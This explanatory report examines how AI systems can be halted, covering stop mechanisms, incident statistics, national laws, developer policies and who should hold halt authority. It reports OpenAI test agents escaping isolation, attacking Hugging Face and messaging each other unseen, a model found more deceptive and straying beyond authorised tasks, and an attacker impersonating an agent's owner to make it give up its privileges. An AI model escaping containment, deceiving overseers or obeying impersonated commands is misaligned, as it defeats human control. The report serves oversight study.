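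| Order | If the model halts | If the connections are cut |
|---|---|---|
| A | Remains paid | Remains paid |
| B | The bank pays tonight | The bank pays tonight |
| C | The program places it | The program cannot place it |
| D | The model never decides on it | The model may decide on it, but the program cannot place it |

Cutting the connections works better here, as long as the supervisor remembers all of them. If the agent also emails orders to some suppliers and she leaves its mailbox connected, order D may still go out. Halting the model as well would prevent that.

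Neither halt affects orders A and B, so someone has to call the supplier and the bank. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives a similar example, in which a business has to find out whether a payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. It warns that people may see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while other systems are still processing the agent's earlier instructions.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that an emergency control may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and their models. It also recommended blocking all connections by default where possible and allowing only the ones an agent needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This would limit what can go wrong and give the wholesaler's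 supervisor a complete list of the connections to cut.

Another approach is to delay when an action becomes final. Perez suggests holding transfers before they settle, keeping deleted files recoverable and delaying outgoing messages. If the bank held the agent's payments for a day, the supervisor could cancel both A and B. This eases Wiener's problem by giving people more time before the harm becomes irreversible. But it also delays every correct payment, so Perez would reserve it for actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait.

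### The least disruptive halt that works

A halt can also stop things that were doing no harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone can intervene, from the chips and data centres that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. An intervention at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, it could block one internet address or disconnect many, or it could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

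CSET's levels largely overlap with Perez's six places, but Perez is mainly concerned with what a halt leaves running, while Feldgoise and colleagues also consider what else it shuts down. They advise officials to find out where an incident is coming from, then choose the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will end it. Officials also need to know who controls each measure, how to contact them and how to check that it worked. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its deployer noticing may require broader measures by several firms.

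The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A company has to prepare before it can use the narrower stops. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security specialists recommend giving every agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. If an agent shares an employee's account, blocking the agent also locks out the employee.

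Looking for the least disruptive measure takes time, and a narrow measure may fail. Suppose that blocking one account costs $10,000 and has a 70 per cent chance of ending an incident, while shutting down the whole service costs $1 million and is certain to end it. If the company tries the block first and it fails, the incident does more harm before the shutdown. Trying the narrow measure first costs less on average if

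cost of narrow measure + chance it fails × harm from the delay < chance it works × cost of broad measure.

With these invented figures, the company should try the block first if the delay would cause less than $2.3 million of harm. Otherwise it should shut everything down and then restore the uninvolved parts. Cutting electricity from the grid comes last on Colgan and colleagues' six-step ladder because it is the least precise and most costly step.

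### Restricting or redirecting

Some interventions remove the danger while keeping the system useful. When US regulators recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over a steering feature, the cars stayed on the road and Tesla sent them a software update that added warnings and restrictions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with programs that screened users' requests and diverted those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Users with harmless questions on those subjects still got an answer, though a worse one.

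The temporary changes that Herrmann favours also keep a system in use. In one of his examples, an AI system recommends replacing a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. The plant's operator suspects that the system is too sensitive, so she raises the threshold for this case. She can also check whether the higher threshold would still have detected past failures. Because such changes end automatically, nobody has to remember to switch the system back.

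That suits an adjustment made for convenience, but it would be risky for a safety restriction, which could end while the fault remained. A restriction like the ones on the Teslas should stay in place until someone has a good reason to lift it.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

Most stop mechanisms let a system run until someone halts it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed the reverse for advanced AI chips. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) explains that under these "operating licences", the chips would stop working unless data centres periodically renewed a digital key. This resembles the old railway rule that a driver should treat a missing signal as a sign of danger.

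How quickly this would halt a system depends on how long each key lasts. With 30-day keys, a chip could run for up to 30 days after a regulator decided to refuse renewal, or 15 days on average, so they would be of little use in an emergency. One-day keys would work much faster, but if the licensing service broke down for two days, every chip that relied on it would stop, including those that hospitals were using.

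A licence also leaves the hardest decision, whether to renew it, to whoever issues it. Perez notes that the scheme is only as good as the evidence used to make that decision. If a regulator renews every key automatically, the scheme adds a risk of breakdown and no benefit.

Critics also object that a remote off switch for chips would be a tempting target for hackers, and HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* adds that reactionary governments could use it to shut down projects. CNAS (2024) cites as a warning the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door for government officials and serious security weaknesses. The Indian Express (2026) reports that redesigning chips could take years. CNAS also accepts that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering, and that countries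 with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips included it.

The think tank RAND has suggested a narrower control called "fixed set". It would let companies export small groups of chips, such as those in games consoles, but make it hard for buyers to combine them into a supercomputer. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes kill switches, considers this much less controversial. Fixed set would limit what people could build with the chips, but it would not halt a system already running on a permitted group.

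An organisation doesn't need new hardware to make stopping the default. At OpenAI, a monitoring system alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the agent, Axios reports. This may work for an agent that takes days to do damage, but at the rate Knight Capital was losing money, it would have lost about $300 million in 30 minutes.

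### Who is giving the order?

An attacker can disable a stop mechanism, as the people behind Triton tried to do, or trigger it. Perez describes a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him control of its administrative privileges.

A system should check who sent a stop command and whether that person is allowed to order that particular stop. Perez argues that these checks should happen outside the agent, which should not get to decide whether a valid command applies to it.

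But checks can keep out the person who most needs to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. He proposes that such equipment have a clearly marked manual control that anyone can use. An oven is safe when it is off, and stopping it needlessly only delays a meal. A false stop is more serious when many people depend on the system. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. Open access makes sense for a local stop with a reliable safe state, but a command that would halt a model for millions of users needs strict checks.

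### Managing without the system

People who rely on a system need something to fall back on when it stops. Perez gives the extreme example of an agent that diverts electricity from the plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a minimum service during a halt, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. This is cheaper than duplicating the whole service, but staff still have to know how to do the work. Doctors who have relied on AI every day may do that work less well without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

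Companies can also switch to another model. Specialists quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise listing every process that depends on AI, finding out which provider each one uses and arranging an alternative for the most important processes. The list matters because two products from different sellers may use the same model and would then stop together.

A stop procedure that nobody has tried may well fail when someone needs it, and many organisations have no tested way to stop an agent. In a 2026 survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had predicted 60 per cent. The company sells security software, so it benefits from alarming figures.

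### Starting again

A halted system can do harm when it restarts. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, the American machine-safety standard requires a reset to the machine's initial state for a category 0 stop, because a machine that resumed mid-movement could injure someone who had reached in to clear a jam.

Aviation has stricter rules for returning a fleet to service. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later. Before any aircraft could fly again, its operator had to complete a list of corrections. The regulator had also grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, after two battery incidents, and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had made approved changes to the batteries. Perez points out that both orders left the return date open and that airlines did not have to wait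 for the accident investigation to end. The regulator needed to know that the corrections had removed the danger, and it can sometimes know this before anyone has explained every detail of what went wrong.

Returning to an earlier version is often the quickest correction, but it can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

An AI agent also has to find out what happened while it was stopped. Suppose the wholesaler's program sent order C but crashed before recording it. When the program restarts, its records show the order as unplaced, so it buys the same goods twice. Programmers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number, which lets the supplier reject duplicates. Someone should also compare the agent's records with those of the supplier and the bank before switching it back on. For this they need records that the agent could not alter and that survived the halt, so whoever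 cuts the power should save a copy first if there is time.

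## Who can halt an AI system today, and how often does anyone do so?

A working stop mechanism is no help if the people who control it would rather keep the system running and nobody else can make them stop it. Perez tried to find out how often anyone halts a harmful AI system, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

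### What stopped harmful systems

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models classified whether an AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped it, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez wrote the questions before the classification began, fixed the rules for settling disagreements before he applied them, and decided many of the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

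Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80 per cent. The table shows what did so in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or minister ordered a stop | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
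| A built-in technical stop | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. In 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Built-in devices were the rarest means of halting a system on the list, and the only ones that resemble a "kill switch".

The figure of 80 per cent for incidents without a stop depends on what counts as a stop. The coding rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruising, and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. However, the rules were applied differently to Uber, whose suspension of its test programme after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg counts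 as a stop even though it also came after the harm. If every such withdrawal counted, the figure would be lower, but nobody has worked out by how much.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing.

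In 506 of the 632, the means to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal power to make its operator use them. In the other 126, nobody had yet built the necessary technology. The operators in the first group could usually have switched off their own systems, so they mainly lacked a reason to do so, rather than the right.

Perez classifies COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, as an example of missing authority. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although researchers had documented its errors and racial skew. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using it, with some cautions, so you could equally say that a court had the authority to stop it and chose not to. The two models disagreed about this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents.

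The pattern reverses when the harm is physical or the system is agentic:

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
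| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A law that let a regulator order a halt would therefore have done little for most of the people these systems physically injured. Even if the law had required the mall to stop its robot before it hit a child, the robot could not reliably detect children.

In this study, "agentic" describes any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents like the wholesaler's. Similarly, 18 of the 51 cases of physical harm in the same column involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

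Somebody stopped 32 per cent of the agentic systems, compared with 18 per cent of the non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether the agentic systems were more dangerous or just made institutions more wary. Another possible reason for the higher rate is that self-driving cars often need a permit, which an agency can suspend.

He found only two systems that seemed to resist a stop. A driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is good evidence of a machine protecting itself. The taxi, for example, may have driven off because it failed to recognise that the officer wanted it to stay. The records end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test.

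### Weaknesses in the figures

The database contains only what people have reported. It leaves out many harms nobody noticed and systems somebody switched off before they hurt anyone, so it cannot show what share of dangerous AI systems people stop.

In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60 per cent. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two coders who nearly always answered "no stop" would often agree. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed five. The main result is more reliable than these scores suggest, because 83 per cent of the 677 incidents that both models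 classified identically throughout had no stop.

The finding about authority is less secure because it depends partly on a coding rule. Under that rule, the models were to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, on the grounds that victims mainly lack a legal right to have the material removed. Someone who thinks the main problem is that no software can reliably screen such content would call the same cases technical. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the share of missing authority fell from 80 per cent to 68. But both models also cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases coded as missing authority. If all of these counted as technical, authority would be missing in only 257 of the 632 cases, or 41 per cent.

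The rule is still defensible because a platform can delete an image that no software could have caught in advance. The United States partly closed this gap in May 2025 with a law that requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The reversal for physical harm and agentic systems depends much less on deepfakes, but it is based on 64 and 35 incidents respectively, and Perez did not preregister a test of it.

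### Grounding the 737 MAX

Perez describes the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as the most consequential order by an agency in his data. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, could have grounded the aircraft after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, but instead it reminded pilots how to cut power to the tail motor. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not corrected, as congressional investigators later revealed. Because those crashes would be spread over several decades, one in the next few months may have seemed unlikely, and the FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a correction.

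The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March. The FAA also said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one the next day, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the two flights. That evidence was preliminary, and the full investigation had barely begun.

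The FAA had certified the aircraft and knew more about it than the other two regulators, but it was the last of the three to act. All three had the authority and the means, so the timing depended on how much evidence each wanted first.

### Keeping Waymo off the freeway

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted against the driverless taxi company Waymo after incidents that injured nobody. Waymo began carrying passengers on the state's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. After some of its cars drove into freeway construction sites, the company paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July.

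On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It noted that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

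The order restricts where Waymo's cars can drive, but they still carry passengers on ordinary streets. It has no end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV decides whether they can return to freeways. The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states.

Restricting the cars may also make some passengers less safe, if they switch to cars with human drivers. Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of how a car will behave among construction workers, and Waymo had already had one chance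 to correct the fault.

The DMV and the FAA could act within days partly because driverless taxis and airliners need official permission to operate, which an agency can suspend. A company generally needs no such permission to run a chatbot or an AI agent.

### Laws written for AI

Perez surveyed forty instruments written specifically to govern AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. This count understates how far the law provides for stopping AI systems. Thirteen of the forty are similar American statutes on companion chatbots, and about a dozen more are voluntary standards, principles or company policies. The survey also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving and flying, so it does not cover the powers that the DMV and the FAA used.

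Some of the seven laws also do very little to stop a running system. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a company that licenses out an AI model must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the hidden label on AI-generated content, but the model keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean acts provide for stopping a running system.

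### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed provisions, but those that bear most directly on running systems do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending or policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

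| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The deployer's human overseer, with a stop that the provider must build in | Halt a high-risk system in a safe state | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | The provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its own use of a high-risk system that may be dangerous even when used as instructed | December 2027 or August 2028 |
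| 79 | A national authority | Order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a dangerous system that breaks the rules | August 2026 |
| 82 | A national authority | Order measures against a high-risk system that obeys the rules but is still dangerous | August 2026 |
| 83 | A national authority | Restrict, ban, withdraw or recall a high-risk system whose provider has not corrected missing paperwork or markings | August 2026 |
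| 93 | The European Commission | Require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | August 2026 |

Article 80 of the EU AI Act lets an authority challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Under Article 81, if one member state takes a measure against a system that breaks the rules and the Commission finds the measure justified, every other member state must restrict the system too.

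Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the stop button in Article 14. But an authority can order a recall, which the act defines to include "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal only keeps the system from reaching new customers. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act. A recall can therefore stop a running system, but slowly, because under Article 79 the authority first has to evaluate the system and then gives the company up to 15 working days to act.

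Deployers can act faster, but Article 26(5) relies on them to notice the danger. They monitor the system using the provider's instructions and usually cannot inspect the model. Overseers may also lack real authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the algorithm that adjusted British pupils' exam grades in 2020. The exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

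Many systems may never need a stop button under the act. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly. The company can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The powers that already apply have limited uses for now. Articles 82 and 83 cover high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems. Authorities can use Article 79 only when a system breaches a rule that already applies, such as the act's list of banned practices. Since 2 December 2026 that list has included apps designed to make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent, so an authority that finds such an app can have it withdrawn or recalled.

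Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots and agents. A provider that disobeys the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model themselves if its risks to society are unacceptable, including the risk that people can no longer shut it down. However, each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

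The July amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The office alone now supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can withdraw or recall these systems, order companies to give it access to them, and fine a company that refuses up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority asks it to act against one of these systems, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is far too long when an agent is deleting files, though it may be reasonable for a loan system that has been treating applicants unfairly for years.

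The act does not cover testing inside a company before release, so it probably would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face stopped them without an order from anyone, and OpenAI took four more days to work out that the agents were its own.

The duty to act can also pass to a company that is less able to stop the system. Under another of the postponed rules, a business that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, will become its provider. To help the new provider comply with the act, the original one will have to tell it about known failures and give it some technical access, but these duties do not include switching the model off in an emergency.

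### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown power since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a company that develops, uses or provides technology covered by the Act to shut it down if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The condition for a shutdown request is unusually clear and does not depend on the company's judgement of the danger.

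But the act does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism. The science minister can only recommend one, so an agency could validly request a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency has it but none is responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

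Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing the system, suspending it temporarily or recalling it, and must notify the authorities. Deployers and users must report the incident and help with the response. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall when necessary, even if the company has not failed in its duties.

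Article 12 applies only after a serious incident. Article 35 lets the authorities suspend or end the use of a system that might cause serious harm, but only if the system was already running when the law took effect. This is the law's clearest power to stop a system before it does harm, and it expires after 18 months in health care, education and finance and after 12 months elsewhere.

China's rules mostly concern what AI services produce. Under measures from 2023, providers must stop generating illegal content when they find it, and regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to make corrections. Rules for human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, go somewhat further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. No other binding law in the survey requires anyone to preserve records when stopping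 a system.

### Reports without a power to stop

The United States has no federal law on halting AI systems. The government used export controls when it intervened against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and a bill that would create a shutdown power has not become law. The most relevant state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include losing control of a model, if this injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

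California gives developers 15 days to report to its Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, rewritten in March 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report to an office in the state's financial regulator. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both laws require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to interrupt the model, or specifies what the recipient should do with the report. Even the 24-hour deadline is long compared with the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost over $460 million. The reports may help officials understand a developer's problems and prepare for future incidents, but the developer still decides whether to stop the model while an incident is under way.

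General laws let regulators halt some AI systems. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete any models built from its customers' images. An outsider cannot easily check that every copy has been deleted, so the commission relies on the company's sworn statement.

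### What developers promise

The companies that build the most advanced models can halt them without anyone's permission. Their published safety policies mostly concern unreleased models. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios, which differ in what its competitors are doing. Google DeepMind promises to withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Perez found nothing in any of these policies about halting a model that customers are already using.

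Microsoft's broader standard of 2022 comes closer by requiring the company's developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every user. If evidence shows that a system is not fit for its purpose, they may discontinue it, but they may instead correct the problem or stop advertising the system for that purpose.

These policies leave the company to judge its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that this could become harder, because AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might also be able to hide evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. Those standards would help only if the people applying them could still tell when evidence was missing.

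A promise to halt development can also require less than it seems to. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued development. This may have been consistent with the policy, since OpenAI had not established that Astra had reached the threshold, but someone outside the company who had read only the promise might have expected a full halt.

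Developers sometimes shelve a model before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

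This is good evidence that a developer will accept a commercial loss because of its own test results. It is weaker evidence that the same company would halt a model already in use, because a halt would interrupt customers' work and the company's published policy does not require one.

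## Who should be able to interfere?

A developer can halt its own model immediately but loses money by doing so. Officials who might order a halt depend on the developer for most of what they know. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the accident at Three Mile Island, asked whether the people on site or a central authority should make such decisions in dangerous systems. He thought there was no good answer for some systems.

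### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest, with little spare time or stock to absorb it.

In a complex system, the people on the spot should decide, because they see unexpected trouble as it develops and may have to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one person's improvisation can disrupt everyone else's work within seconds, so a central authority should decide and the others should carry out its orders exactly.

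| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Either arrangement works (most factories) | Central command (dams) |
| Complex | People on the spot decide (universities) | Needs both (nuclear plants) |

Perrow believed that no organisation could train its staff both to obey instantly and to think for themselves. He concluded that systems needing both will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He also concluded that countries should give up nuclear power because its accidents could be so terrible.

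Perez also describes agentic AI as complex and tightly coupled. The wholesaler's buying agent is complex because a model, a mailbox and a bank account can interact in ways nobody expected. But how tightly coupled it is depends partly on the bank. If the bank holds payments for a day, the supervisor has time to ask someone what to do. Designers can therefore sometimes ease Perrow's dilemma by slowing a system down, regardless of who is in command.

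### Aircraft carriers and the line-stop cord

Some organisations seem to manage both kinds of decision. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, described how American aircraft carriers operate. Jets land about a minute apart on a short, crowded deck, close to fuel and weapons. The navy is strictly hierarchical, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if he or she sees a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong.

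A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and honoured the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

Aircraft carriers avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting anyone stop flight operations but having officers decide when to resume. This makes sense because a sailor needs to know much less to recognise a danger than to run the deck.

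Carriers are an unusually favourable case, however. Their crews train together constantly, and a sailor who ignores a danger may die from it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety of American nuclear weapons. He found that organisations that were also highly disciplined had a series of near-accidents and tended to hide mistakes to avoid blame. He thought the evidence favoured Perrow.

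Toyota gives similar authority to workers on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. Even then, only one section stops at first, because a few spare cars between sections keep the others busy. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little. Other carmakers that copied the cord found installing it easier than persuading workers that their managers wanted them to use it.

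An AI company could let any employee pause an agent working inside the company, and promise not to punish anyone who does so needlessly. But the examples of the sailor and the worker don't support letting any employee shut down a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because their halts delay only a few aircraft or cars and are easy to undo.

### Comparing the candidates

Anyone given the power to halt an AI system should know enough to use that power well, be able to act fast enough, want to halt the system when they should, be held accountable for mistakes, and be limited in how much harm they could do by misusing the power.

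| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Incentive to halt | Accountability | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the situation, knows less about the machine | Seconds to minutes | Often weak, because a halt interrupts work | To an employer | Small, usually one system |
| Designer | Knows the machine, may not see it in use | Minutes to days | Mixed: fears scandal, loses sales | To customers, shareholders and courts | Large, reaches every customer |
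| Affected bystander | Sees the harm, little else | Immediate if there is a button | Strong | Very little | Small for one machine, large for a shared service |
| Independent evaluator | Good, if the developer gives access | Days to weeks | Fairly strong, unless the developer pays | To whoever appoints them | Moderate: could favour a rival or leak secrets |
| Infrastructure firm | Sees servers and traffic, not their purpose | Minutes | Weak, because it loses a customer | Mostly through contracts | Large, hosts many systems |
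| Regulator | Depends on reports, can compare many cases | Days to months | Mixed: fears both disasters and complaints | To courts and elected politicians | Large |
| Court | Learns from the two sides | Days to years | Neutral | Through appeals and published reasons | Small |
| Automatic stop | Only what its sensors measure | Fractions of a second | Does not need one | Falls on whoever set the threshold | Attackers may trigger it |

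Operators can act fastest and know the particular situation best, and adopting the carriers' rule against punishing needless halts would improve their incentives with little downside. The designer's weaknesses are harder to remove, because a company cannot easily become indifferent to its revenue, and the control that lets it stop a dangerous model everywhere also lets it cut off any customer it likes.

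Bystanders are good at stopping machines they can see, such as escalators. But a woman whose bank refuses her a loan may not know that a model made the decision, and if she had a button to stop the model, pressing it would also stop it for every other applicant. A right to have a person reconsider her case would serve her better.

An organisation that an AI system attacks is a bystander, but it can defend itself much better than other bystanders can. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped them without needing anyone's permission or knowing whose they were.

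The later investigation showed what independent evaluators can add. The first accounts described a single system that had gone astray while pursuing its test objective. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own. According to Perez, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board. This is important to know before restarting such a test, but the information came five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so evaluators who work at this pace cannot be responsible for deciding on an emergency halt.

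An infrastructure firm, such as a cloud company, can shut down a server within minutes, but it may not know whether the agent on it is attacking a hospital's systems or operating them. The firm is therefore better suited to carrying out someone else's order than to deciding whether to shut an agent down.

Courts have to hear both sides and explain their decisions, so they are good at reviewing a halt but poor at starting one, which an automatic stop does well even though it cannot review anything. This suggests dividing the power by the length of the halt. An operator, an automatic device or an organisation under attack could begin a short halt on weak evidence, but a longer one would have to be approved by someone who must give reasons and whose decision others can overturn. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government show what happens without such an arrangement.

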